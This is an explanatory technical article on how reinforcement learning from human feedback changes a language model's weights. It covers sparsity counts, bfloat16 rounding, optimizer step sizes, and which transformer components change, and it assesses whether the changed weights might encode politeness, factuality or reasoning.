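# What the weights changed by RLHF represent: politeness, factuality, reasoning and other functions

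## Background: how RLHF changes a model and what is being asked about the changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people rate more highly. Developers apply it to a model that has already learned to write by predicting a very large body of text. RLHF changes the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine its outputs. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged. Balashov (2025) took up the same finding in a July preprint, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models*, asked what the changed weights represent, and suggested that they might be the ones behind politeness, factuality and reasoning.

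### The parts of a transformer that hold weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture in terms of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every part of the network adds its output. The vector starts as that token's row in the embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary.

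A stack of layers then updates the vector. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block.

The attention block consists of several attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to the current one. Each head has four matrices. The model multiplies the current position's vector by the query matrix and each earlier position's vector by the key matrix, then weights each earlier position by how well the two results match. The value matrix determines what information the head takes from each position, and the output matrix writes the weighted sum back into the residual stream.

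The feed-forward block works on each position separately. One matrix turns the vector into thousands of numbers, a non-linear function damps some of them and lets others through, and another matrix maps the result back to the residual stream. (Llama and many other recent models add a gating matrix.) The numbers in the middle are the neurons. Ferrando and colleagues report an interpretation in which the weights leading into a neuron act as a pattern detector, and the weights leading out hold the vector that the neuron adds when the pattern appears. A neuron in this sense is a value that the model computes as it runs, not a weight.

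Normalisation steps rescale the vector before each block, using a learned scale for each dimension and sometimes a learned shift. Bias terms are constants added after a matrix multiplication. Ferrando and colleagues note that Llama, PaLM and OLMo leave them out of the attention and feed-forward matrices. At the end, the unembedding matrix, often called the output matrix, converts the last vector into one score per token, occasionally with an added bias. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so the score for a word such as "sorry" is a sum of contributions from all the heads and feed-forward blocks, and a behaviour can therefore have many small sources.

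### From pretraining to RLHF

Pretraining produces a base model by training it to predict the next token across a large corpus. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how a base model and a further-trained version of it continue the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with the governor of Florida and fragments of what looks like a calendar page. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training that base model further, produces two sentences stating that Bush was president and when he served.

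Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. It keeps the next-token objective but uses example conversations, so that the model learns to answer a prompt instead of continuing it. In the classic form of RLHF, people then compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way in 2022, with about 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. SFT pushes the model towards one particular text, token by token, whereas RLHF scores whole responses and also pushes the model away from bad ones. According to Lambert, SFT teaches the model the format of answers and the basic ability to follow instructions, while preference training mainly changes its style and gives a smaller gain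 in capability.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Tülu 3 used SFT on about a million examples, then preference training on about a million pairs, then RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. Such checks don't reward tone, so there is little reason to look for politeness among the weights that RLVR changed. But Mukherjee and colleagues count both preference training and RLVR as reinforcement learning, and so does Balashov, whose list of possible functions ranges from politeness to reasoning.

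### How a reward or a preference becomes a weight update

Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, derive a single formula that has pretraining, SFT, RLHF and RLVR as special cases. At each step, the training program computes the gradient of a response's log-probability, which is the direction to shift the weights to make that response more likely. It then multiplies the gradient by a coefficient, which is positive to make the response more likely or negative to make it less likely. The algorithms differ mainly in where they get the responses and how they set the coefficient.

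Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) lets the model write a response and scores it. A separate value model estimates what score to expect, and the difference between the actual and the expected score, the advantage, becomes the coefficient. PPO also tracks the ratio between the response's new and old probabilities, token by token, and removes the incentive to push that ratio far from one, so that no single batch of data moves the model too far. In RLHF the quantity to maximise usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

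average reward − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' output probabilities are, and β sets the price of moving away.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use the value model. According to *GRPO-RM* (2025), it samples several outputs for each question and computes the advantages within the group. Suppose a model gives four answers to a problem and one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so the right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, before any rescaling. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no update.

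Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a reward model nor fresh responses. It takes pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and minimises

−log σ( β [ log p(preferred)/p₀(preferred) − log p(rejected)/p₀(rejected) ] )

where p is the probability under the current model, p₀ the probability under the starting model and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each step raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the push weakens as the gap between them widens. Some writers do not count DPO as reinforcement learning, since the model never acts and receives a reward. Mukherjee and colleagues do count it, and the term RLHF covers it here too.

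The objectives of these algorithms do not include explicit terms for politeness or factuality, and they do not assign either to particular weights. Training applies the gradient to every weight that the developers have not frozen. If some of the changed weights have a recognisable function, researchers have to discover it after training.

### The weight update and the updated subnetwork

The weight update is the difference between a model's weights after a training stage and before it. If θ⁰ stands for the list of all n weights before and θ¹ for the list after, the update is θ¹ − θ⁰, and Mukherjee and colleagues define its sparsity as

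1 − (number of non-zero entries in θ¹ − θ⁰) / n

If RLHF changes 200 of a model's 1,000 weights, the update sparsity is 0.8, the fraction of weights left unchanged. The weights that changed make up the updated subnetwork. Researchers record it as a mask, a list with a one for each changed weight and a zero for each of the others.

In practice, a weight change counts as "not zero" if it is larger than some tolerance, and the choice of tolerance can decide the result. *What Broke & Why* (2026) used a tolerance of one per cent of each weight matrix's standard deviation, and no weight in either of its two runs changed by more than that.

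The word "subnetwork" also suggests a working part of the model, like a circuit, but the mask only lists which weights changed. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that a sparse update does not make a sparse model. The unchanged weights still take part in every computation. Changing a minority of the weights can also affect every neuron. In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, each neuron has 4,096 input weights from that stream. If training changed one weight in five, spread evenly, about 800 of those input weights would change for every neuron.

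### Why a base model and its chat version are the wrong pair

Comparing a base model with the chat model its developers release shows the combined effect of SFT and RLHF. SFT changes the large majority of weights, while reinforcement learning changes a minority, so the difference between the two models mostly reflects SFT. Lambert's example about the president has the same limitation for behaviour, since it shows the combined effect of all training after pretraining. A chat model's politeness, for instance, may come from the example conversations used in SFT.

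Isolating the effect of the reinforcement learning stage requires checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from immediately before and immediately after it. For Tülu 3 8B, Mukherjee and colleagues compared the SFT checkpoint with the DPO checkpoint. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public checkpoints at the base, SFT, DPO and final stages for several OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 models, with 1 to 32 billion weights. *Represented but misread* (2026) includes a version of OLMo 3 7B that went through reinforcement learning straight from the base model, without SFT, so its base and final models can be compared directly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also skipped SFT, but its rewards were for checkable answers, which makes it more useful for studying reasoning than politeness.

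Even when a pair of checkpoints is available, comparing them requires care. The final checkpoint in a chain has often been through RLVR after DPO, so comparing it with the SFT checkpoint mixes the effects of preferences and verifiable rewards. *Coopshift* (2026) also applies the label "aligned" to checkpoints from different training methods. Of its seven model lineages, four use a DPO model and one uses a model trained with GRPO on mathematics. The parent of an SFT model can also be easy to misidentify. InternLM2 7B has two releases that look like the base model, but one differs from the actual parent by additional pretraining, so using that release would count the pretraining as part of the update.

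The effect of RLHF on the weights is harder to isolate in the largest commercial models. According to Lambert, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude now go through many rounds of training, which can include training specialised models and merging their weights. Such a model may have no single pair of checkpoints from before and after RLHF, and outsiders could not download them anyway. Nearly everything researchers can say about how RLHF changes the weights comes from open models, most of them fairly small.

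### What Balashov asked

In the conclusion of a preprint, Balashov writes that the small size of the updated subnetwork raises the question of what it represents, and suggests an answer: "Perhaps they are the neurons controlling politeness, factuality, reasoning, etc." If so, Balashov adds, one might design more targeted interventions or monitor the weights for unwanted drift.

Balashov did not test this conjecture. The experiments in the preprint examine how many weights change, how the changes are spread across the layers, how much the changed positions overlap between runs, and whether training only those positions gives the same model. Balashov did not alter a group of changed weights to see whether the model becomes ruder or less accurate. He lists this among the limitations and suggests mapping the subnetwork to the model's functions in later work.

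The preprint is a poor source for numbers. Its measurements largely repeat those of Mukherjee and colleagues, including identical test scores for the models in which only the subnetwork was trained, so it does not independently confirm their results. Balashov does not explain where the figures differ. For instance, the preprint reports that 76.0 per cent of the weights of Tülu 3 8B were unchanged after DPO, at a stated tolerance of 0.00001. Mukherjee and colleagues report 81.4 per cent at that tolerance, and 76.0 per cent only when the tolerance is at least a hundred times smaller. The preprint also wrongly expands GRPO as "Gated PPO". Its question is still a good one and does not depend on these figures.

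Asking what the weights changed by RLHF represent involves three questions. One is whether the changed weights form a distinct set. To count as distinct, the set should not exist only because of the tolerance chosen for counting a weight as changed, and it should recur when developers repeat the training with other data or another random seed.

Another question is whether anyone can assign a function to the set of changed weights, or to parts of it. Having changed during training is weak evidence of a function. Stronger evidence would come from an intervention, such as restoring the old values of some weights and finding that the politeness disappears while the model's other abilities remain. Even then, those weights might activate politeness that is stored elsewhere in the model. Lambert describes a view that post-training mainly draws out abilities the base model already has, though he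 expects it to hold only where the post-training is light. To the extent that it holds, the knowledge behind a factual answer could sit entirely in weights that RLHF never changed, with the changed ones affecting only whether the model uses it.

The third question is whether such an assignment would be useful. Editing the weights for politeness would have to work better than changing the prompt or retraining the model, and monitoring them would have to reveal harmful drift that ordinary behavioural tests miss. The three questions can have different answers. RLHF might change politeness in a way that researchers can find and edit, such as along a direction in the residual stream, even if the list of changed weights doesn't help them find it.

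## How many weights change, and how the number format affects the count

Published figures for the share of weights that reinforcement learning leaves unchanged range from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent. Most of that spread comes from differences in how researchers count unchanged weights. They use different number formats and different tests of equality, and some compare the model before and after a whole training run, while others compare it before and after a single step.

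### Sparsity in public checkpoints

Mukherjee and colleagues treated two stored values as equal when they differed by no more than 0.00001. Update sparsity, the share of weights left unchanged, ranged from 68.5 to 96.0 per cent across ten public pairs of checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. DeepSeekMath 7B, trained with GRPO, had the lowest figure, and Eurus 7B, trained with KTO, a relative of DPO, had the highest. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had 86.0 per cent after about 8,000 training steps. Three SFT stages, measured the same way, left only 6 to 15 per cent of the weights unchanged.

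Two figures in the paper's appendix complicate this range. A Mistral model trained with ORPO, another preference method, is listed at 53.2 per cent. A Llama 3 Instruct model is listed at 76.4 per cent in the appendix but 86.5 per cent in the main table, apparently because the main table's number was taken from the next row. The contrast with SFT is still large in every version of the count.

### Tests of the cause

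The KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to its starting point, made little difference to how many weights changed when Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO. They found 69.8 per cent of weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8 per cent without it. They conclude that gradient clipping, which caps the size of an update, matters equally little, though they give no separate figures for it. RL can also produce a sparse update without a preceding SFT stage, as it did in DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

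Longer training changes more weights, but with diminishing effect. In a run of PRIME, an algorithm that also rewards intermediate steps of a solution, the share of unchanged weights fell before levelling off at around 80 per cent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for more than 20 times as many steps and ended with a similar share unchanged.

The number of weights that changed depended strongly on how close the training text was to what the model would have written anyway. SFT of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers left 91.2 per cent of the weights unchanged, a figure typical of RL. An iterated version left 69.4 per cent unchanged. DPO on text unlike the model's own output left only about 7 per cent unchanged in two models. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a model needs little adjustment to learn from sequences to which it already assigns high probability.

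These comparisons show that sparse and dense updates do not correspond exactly to RL and SFT. They are weaker evidence that the data causes the difference, because some of the models are public checkpoints that different teams trained with different settings, and Mukherjee and colleagues do not report whether the learning rates matched. The learning rate scales every training step, and later work gives it a central role in explaining how many weights change.

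### How bfloat16 rounds small changes away

Developers store most large models in bfloat16, which uses 16 bits per number: one for the sign, eight for the scale and seven for the digits. Seven bits allow 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values depends on how large the number is.

A weight of about 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring representable values are about 0.00012 apart. If training moves the weight by less than half that distance, about 0.00006, the new value rounds back to the old one and the saved weight is unchanged.

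Stored values near 0.0005 are much closer together, about 0.000004 apart, so a change of 0.000002 is enough to move a weight to the next one. But the tolerance of 0.00001 is more than twice this gap, so the weight can move by one or two stored values and still count as unchanged. Above roughly 0.002, stored values are more than 0.00001 apart, so any change in the stored weight is counted.

Mukherjee and colleagues repeated their count with tolerances down to 0.00000001, which is close to requiring exact equality. The effect varies greatly between models:

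| Model | Training | Unchanged at 0.00001 (%) | Unchanged at 0.00000001 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4 | 76.0 |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2 | 87.6 |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8 | 52.5 |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0 | 71.8 |

The Eurus model trained with KTO had the smallest share of changed weights in the group under the original test, but its share is ordinary under the stricter one. About a quarter of its weights had changed by amounts too small for the original test to detect. Across all twelve checkpoints in the appendix, between 50.4 and 87.6 per cent of weights were unchanged by the stricter test.

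### A relative test of equality

In November 2025, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with one that scales with the weight. They count a weight as unchanged if

|new − old| ≤ 0.001 × max(|new|, |old|)

Two different bfloat16 values always differ by more than about 0.4 per cent of the larger one, so a pair can pass this test only if the two stored values are identical. The old test used a fixed tolerance, which can miss real changes. In one of their examples, a weight doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002, moving past more than a hundred stored values, and the old test would count it as unchanged. They also describe the opposite error, in which two numbers near 1,024 differ by more than 0.00001 but round to the same bfloat16 value. That error cannot arise when both numbers have already been rounded to bfloat16, so for saved checkpoints the fixed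 tolerance can only make the update look sparser than it is.

With the relative test, RL left between 36 and 92 per cent of weights unchanged, and SFT left between 0.6 and 18.8 per cent unchanged. The lowest RL figures, 38.4 and 36.3 per cent, come from two versions of a 1.5-billion-weight model that Nvidia trained for an unusually long time on a mixture of mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instructions. Shorter runs from the same starting model, on mathematics or code alone, left 45 to 54 per cent unchanged. RL often changes only a minority of the weights, but in several of these models it changed most of the stored values.

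The models in that count all learned from verifiable rewards. Preference training is more relevant to politeness, and the strict column in the table above is still the closest thing to an exact count for it.

Zhu and colleagues then raised the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared, although the paper gives no figures for this experiment. If the unchanged weights had received no gradient, larger steps would not have changed them. Both this result and the table suggest looking at the weights before they are rounded.

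### What 32-bit weights show

A typical training program keeps two copies of the model. The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, updates a master copy stored in 32-bit numbers, which can record very small changes. The program rounds this master copy to make a bfloat16 copy for each pass through the network. It also sends the bfloat16 copy to the machines that generate the model's answers.

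In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the 32-bit and bfloat16 copies of the weights before and after each update while training Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights. In a GRPO run, only 0.54 per cent of the 32-bit weights stayed the same from one update to the next, compared with about 99.4 per cent of the bfloat16 weights. Both copies came from the same training, so the difference is due to rounding alone. Four other RL set-ups, including one in which the model acted as an agent, gave nearly the same percentages.

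When the weights were rounded to FP16, which also has 16 bits but uses ten of them for the digits, 2.4 per cent of the weights changed at each update. When they were rounded to FP8, which has only eight bits, 0.07 per cent changed. A coarser format therefore gives a smaller "updated subnetwork".

These measurements are useful to engineers because, if 99 per cent of the bfloat16 values are unchanged, the training program only has to send the other 1 per cent. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) studied the question for this reason in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, and worked out why rounding removes most of the changes.

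### Step size and the learning rate

At each step about 99 per cent of the weights in their experiments had a non-zero gradient. This counts against the idea, which Mukherjee and colleagues had favoured, that most of the network receives no training signal. The explanation lies in Adam, the optimiser that nearly all developers of language models use. Adam changes a weight by

learning rate × (running average of recent gradients) / √(running average of their squares)

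If a weight's gradient stays constant at g, the fraction equals g/√(g²), which is 1 or −1 whatever the size of g, so the weight moves by exactly the learning rate. If the gradient keeps switching sign, the average in the numerator approaches zero and the weight hardly moves. Step size therefore depends mainly on the learning rate and on how consistent the gradients are. Miahi and Belilovsky prove that, with the default settings, no step can exceed ten times the learning rate.

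The learning rate was 0.000003. A change shows up in bfloat16 only if it exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size, so a typical single step can alter only weights smaller than 256 × 0.000003, or about 0.0008. In the five models examined, between 94.8 and 97.6 per cent of the weights are larger than that. The weight of 0.0005 in the earlier example would change after one step, while the weight of 0.02 would need about 20 steps in the same direction.

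A developer could in principle raise the learning rate until most of the weights changed visibly, but GRPO became unstable above about 0.000005 in their experiments. RL generally uses smaller learning rates than SFT for this reason, so some of the contrast between RL's sparse updates and SFT's dense ones may come from step size. The cleanest test would be to train the same checkpoint both ways with the same learning rate and number of steps.

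### One step and a whole run

The figure of 99 per cent from Miahi and Belilovsky describes a single step, whereas the 36 to 92 per cent from Zhu and colleagues describes a whole run. Both can be true of the same model. The 32-bit copy keeps the small changes that rounding removes from the bfloat16 copy, and after enough steps in one direction the accumulated change reaches the next bfloat16 value. (If a developer trains in bfloat16 without a 32-bit copy, the small changes are lost for good.)

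Rounding at each step cannot by itself explain why so many weights are unchanged at the end of a run. If Adam moved every weight steadily in one direction at that learning rate, a weight of 0.02 would change visibly after 20 steps, and these runs last for hundreds or thousands. Most weights must therefore move back and forth. As a rough illustration, a weight that takes 400 steps of 0.000003, each in a random direction, typically ends up about 0.00006 from where it started. That is about the threshold for a visible change in a weight of 0.02, so some weights of that size would change and others would not.

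Updates also tend to change the same weights repeatedly. If each step changed a random 1 per cent of weights, 98 per cent would have changed at least once after 400 steps. In the PRIME run, Mukherjee and colleagues found that 72 per cent of the weights were the same in every checkpoint they compared, 20 per cent differed at the end, and 8 per cent had changed and changed back. Hu and colleagues found that by the tenth update, roughly three-quarters of the weights that changed had already changed in an earlier update. This is probably partly because an update of the same size is much more likely to change the stored value of a small weight than a large one.

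### Three explanations of the sparsity

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity to RL, or more exactly to training on text close to the model's own. The 32-bit measurements rule out the strong version of this view, that RL leaves most of the network unchanged. A weaker version could still be true, in which training on such text makes smaller or less consistent updates to most weights than training on other text does.

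The diagonal Fisher information of a weight measures how sensitive the probabilities of the model's own answers are to that weight. In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) prove that a weight's expected gradient is at most a reward-dependent factor times the square root of this sensitivity. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the 1 per cent of weights with the highest sensitivity included 47 per cent of those with the largest gradients, compared with 1 per cent by chance. Large gradients can therefore be concentrated in a few weights even when almost every weight has a non-zero gradient. This does not fully explain why updates are sparse, because Adam largely removes the effect of gradient size on update size.

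Miahi and Belilovsky explain sparsity as a by-product of numerical precision and step size. Their account predicts the per-step figures well, and it fits an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues in which sparsity vanished when all of training used 32-bit numbers. It explains less about which of the larger weights eventually change over a long run.

Zhu and colleagues take a position between these two. They argue that RL has an optimisation bias, meaning it tends to make larger changes in particular regions of each weight matrix, and that rounding removes the smaller changes elsewhere, which makes the sparsity visible. They note that their training software accumulated changes in 32-bit numbers, so small changes in a consistent direction would eventually have added up to one large enough to survive rounding. Their main evidence is that separate runs from one model change many of the same positions.

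To find out where the bias comes from, Zhu and colleagues rotated some of the weight matrices in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base in ways that cancel out, and also reordered the attention heads in one of those layers. The modified model computes exactly the same function as the original. After RL, the changed positions in those two layers matched those from an ordinary run no better than chance, while the match in the other layers remained high. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the structure of the pretrained weights determines where the changes appear. This seems right, but the experiment does not distinguish their explanation from the rounding account, because a rotation also changes the size of each weight, which changes how large an update must be to be visible.

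The evidence suggests that RL at its usual learning rates moves nearly every weight a little, some more consistently than others, and that bfloat16 records only the movements that are large relative to the weight. In a model released in bfloat16, any new behaviour must come from the stored values that changed, because the others are identical. But the list of changed weights is an imperfect guide to their functions, because whether a stored weight changes depends partly on its size. The rotation experiment also shows that the list can be completely different for a layer with the same function.

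### Sparsity and rank

Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the rank of the update matrices, which is the number of independent directions in each one. In four models the average rank was between 99.2 and 99.8 per cent of the maximum. They conclude that RL changes few weights but does not confine the update to a small subspace.

Rank ignores size, however. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 components, each with a singular value that gives its size, and the rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. Suppose an update has 4,096 singular values, one equal to 100 and the rest equal to 0.1. Its rank is 4,096, yet the largest component accounts for 99.6 per cent of its total squared size. Mukherjee and colleagues report the rank of the updates but not their singular values, so their result doesn't show whether a few components account for most of the size.

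Rounding can also raise the rank. Consider an update to four weights:

| | |
|---|---|
| 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 |

The first column is twice the second, so the matrix has rank 1. If rounding changes the smallest entry from 2 to 0, the columns are no longer proportional and the rank rises to 2. The matrix still lies mostly along its original direction, with the larger of the two singular values accounting for 96 per cent of the squared size. Rounding most of the small entries to zero could likewise make a low-rank update with millions of entries nearly full rank.

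Indirect evidence suggests that changing the weights in only a few directions can be enough. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a correction whose rank the developer fixes in advance. Zhu and colleagues cite a report by John Schulman and the company Thinking Machines Lab in which LoRA matched ordinary RL even at rank 1, where the correction to each matrix has a single direction. Such a correction can therefore produce the same gain in performance, though ordinary training may reach that gain by a different route. Later experiments on reasoning test more directly whether a single direction accounts for the improvement.

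## Which parts of the network change: attention, feed-forward blocks, embeddings and biases

Reinforcement learning changes weights in every layer of the network. Which parts change most depends on how researchers measure the change. The number of changed weights is nearly even across the large matrices, but attention weights often rank first when researchers measure how far the weights moved.

### Counts by layer and matrix

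In two models, one trained with DPO and one with PRIME, Mukherjee and colleagues compared the share of unchanged weights across layers and across the matrices within each layer, using their usual tolerance of 0.00001. The shares were similar at every depth and for the attention and feed-forward matrices.

The normalisation weights were the exception and hardly changed. Rounding probably explains part of this. A normalisation scale usually starts at 1 before pretraining and stays far larger than a typical matrix weight. A scale of 0.6 must move by about 0.002 before the change registers in bfloat16, which takes about 650 steps in the same direction at a learning rate of 0.000003. A weight of 0.02 needs only about 20 steps. Balashov suggests, without testing either idea, that these weights receive very small gradients or that changing them would upset the model's balance of features. Small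 gradients alone would not stop the weights from changing, because Adam largely cancels out gradient size.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, extended the count to the embedding and output matrices. They compared 7-billion-weight models trained by RLVR with models trained by SFT, again with a tolerance of 0.00001. In the RL models, the embedding and output matrices changed infrequently, and most of the changes fell in the "intermediate layers". The paper seems to use this term for all the transformer layers between the embedding and the output, since the amount of change in them did not depend on their depth. This would match the even profile in Mukherjee and colleagues.

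SFT also barely changed the embedding and normalisation weights, but it changed the output matrix substantially. Wu and colleagues attribute the change in the output matrix to SFT's use of a specific correct token at each position. This is plausible, but the models came from different teams, and a larger learning rate could have had the same effect. A simpler explanation for the small change in the embeddings is that, when the embedding and output matrices are separate, a token's embedding row receives a gradient only if that token appears in the training text. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, most of which may never appear in a training run on mathematics.

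### Larger changes in queries and keys

In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo 2 7B Instruct on the same school-level mathematics problems in two separate runs. The model learned from its own answers in the GRPO run and from answers written by DeepSeek-R1 in the SFT run. They saved 20 checkpoints from each run and subtracted the starting weights from each checkpoint's weights, matrix by matrix.

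They measured each update by its normalised Frobenius norm. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so a few large changes can outweigh many small ones. By this measure, the query and key matrices changed most in both runs. SFT produced larger changes than GRPO, both overall and in the feed-forward matrices of the middle layers.

The difference between the two runs is hard to interpret because the learning rate was about 50 times higher for SFT (0.00005) than for GRPO (0.000001). Rajani and colleagues tried higher rates for GRPO, but training was unstable and the model ended up worse than it started. They call the norms a rough measure for this reason.

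The ranking of matrices within each run does not have that problem, but it comes from a single model, OLMo 2. Unlike Llama, OLMo 2 normalises its queries and keys before comparing them, which could affect how far the query and key matrices move. The ranking also leaves out the embeddings, the output matrix and the normalisation weights, so we cannot use it to check what Wu and colleagues found about them.

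Work on SFT suggests that the training data can also affect which parts change most. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) compared models fine-tuned on a language with models fine-tuned on mathematics. In the Japanese model, the attention matrices changed most, particularly in the first and last couple of layers. In the mathematics model, the attention and feed-forward matrices both changed considerably in the second half of the network.

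Some measures of weight change leave out parts of the network. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines a layer's change as the square root of the summed squared changes in its four attention matrices. This measure can rank the layers, but it cannot show whether attention changed more than the feed-forward blocks.

### Qwen2.5-7B and its Instruct version

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, report a much more lopsided result from comparing the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All the changes above a threshold they call the salience floor were in the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention blocks. The feed-forward changes were at or below it.

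Liu and colleagues attribute these changes to RLHF, but the Instruct model also went through SFT. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) tracked both stages in a 4-billion-weight model and found that RL moved the weights much less than the SFT before it. If Qwen2.5 followed the same pattern, a threshold that keeps only the largest changes would mostly keep those from SFT. Many feed-forward weights probably also changed, but by less than the threshold.

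### How the measure changes the ranking

These results can all be true because they measure different things. Suppose an attention matrix has 100 weights, each of size 0.01, and training changes 25 of them by 0.002. A feed-forward matrix has 400 weights, each of size 0.05, and training changes all of them by 0.001.

| Measure | Attention matrix | Feed-forward matrix | Changed more |
|---|---|---|---|
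| Share of weights changed | 25% | 100% | Feed-forward |
| Frobenius norm of the change | 0.01 | 0.02 | Feed-forward |
| Change relative to the matrix's own norm | 10% | 2% | Attention |
| Weights that moved by more than 0.0015 | 25 | 0 | Attention |

If training changes each of the 25 weights in an attention matrix by 0.002 and each of the 400 weights in a feed-forward matrix by 0.001, the Frobenius norm of the attention update is 0.002 × √25 = 0.01 and that of the feed-forward update is 0.001 × √400 = 0.02. The feed-forward update is therefore larger in absolute terms. But if the original attention matrix has a norm of 0.1 and the original feed-forward matrix has a norm of 1, the attention update is larger in relative terms, at 10% compared with 2%. Counting only weights that changed by more than 0.0015 would place all the changes in attention, even though training moved every feed-forward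 weight.

A count like Mukherjee and colleagues' would therefore rank the feed-forward matrix first, while a threshold like Liu and colleagues' would exclude it entirely. Other thresholds would give different results. At 0.0005, for example, the feed-forward matrix would have 400 changes and attention would have 25.

The choice of measure is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement, since the studies also used different models and training stages. Applying all four measures to one pair of checkpoints, from immediately before and after preference training, would show how much disagreement remains when the model and training stage are the same.

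### Output biases and the word "Thanks"

Balashov also claims that RL frequently changed output biases, for example to make "Thanks" more likely as a polite reply. An output bias is a constant that the model adds to a token's score at every position, whatever the text. This is the preprint's most specific suggestion about where politeness might be, but no table or figure supports it.

The main models in the preprint do not appear to have output biases to change. They belong to the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families or, like DeepSeekMath, use the Llama design. The standard Hugging Face code for all three families creates the output matrix without a bias. Qwen2.5 does have biases, but in its query, key and value matrices.

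Balashov may have meant the rows of the output matrix. The score for "Thanks" is the dot product of its row and the normalised final vector in the residual stream. If the final vectors for most texts share a component, moving the row towards that component raises the score almost everywhere, much as a bias would. Wu and colleagues found few changes in the output matrix after RL, which counts against this reading. However, their models learned from checkable answers and were not rewarded for saying thank you. Counting the changes in the output matrix after preference training would be a better test.

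Other parts of the network can also act like a bias. In Qwen2.5, the bias on the value matrix adds the same constant vector to the value at every position. A head's attention weights sum to one, so this constant passes through the weighted average unchanged, and the head adds the same vector to the residual stream at every position. A feed-forward neuron that is active on nearly all text has a similar effect. In some later experiments on reasoning, researchers train such constant vectors directly.

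However, a constant is a crude way to produce politeness, because adding 1 to the score for "Thanks" multiplies its odds by about 2.7 at every position, even in the middle of a sentence or a line of code. A polite model has to make the word more likely where a person might say it. That depends on the context, which the attention and feed-forward blocks process before the output matrix produces any scores.

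### Size of change and effect on behaviour

The part of the network that changes most need not be the part that carries the behaviour. For a small update, the effect on a score is approximately

change in score ≈ sum over weights of (sensitivity of the score to the weight × change in the weight)

Suppose training moves one group of weights by 0.02 in total and another by only 0.002. The score for a refusal rises by 1 per unit of movement in the first group and by 50 per unit in the second. The first group then raises the score by 0.02 and the second by 0.1, so the group that moved a tenth as far has five times the effect. Large changes can also cancel each other out, or affect only text unrelated to refusals.

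Liu and colleagues use the location of the changes to suggest that RLHF modifies attention so that it routes safety signals through existing feed-forward neurons. They report in support that none of the 50 neurons they had linked to behaviour overlapped with the weights that changed above their threshold. But those neurons are in the feed-forward blocks, and every change above the threshold was in attention, so the overlap had to be zero. The weight comparison therefore does not test the mechanism, which could still be right.

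Mukherjee and colleagues found that training changed weights evenly across the layers. From this they suggest that recovering the trained model's behaviour requires updating every layer. But some of those changes may have no effect on the behaviour that the reward was meant to improve.

When Rajani and colleagues trained only the query and key matrices during SFT, benchmark scores either stayed the same or fell, so the matrices that changed most in ordinary training were not enough to produce its gains. They also suspected that changes to the middle feed-forward blocks had caused SFT's losses on tests of knowledge, because earlier research had linked those blocks to the recall of facts. Freezing the feed-forward matrices during training raised scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but lowered them on other benchmarks, and they call the result inconclusive. Freezing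 is also an imperfect test, because the remaining weights can learn something different from what they learned in the original run.

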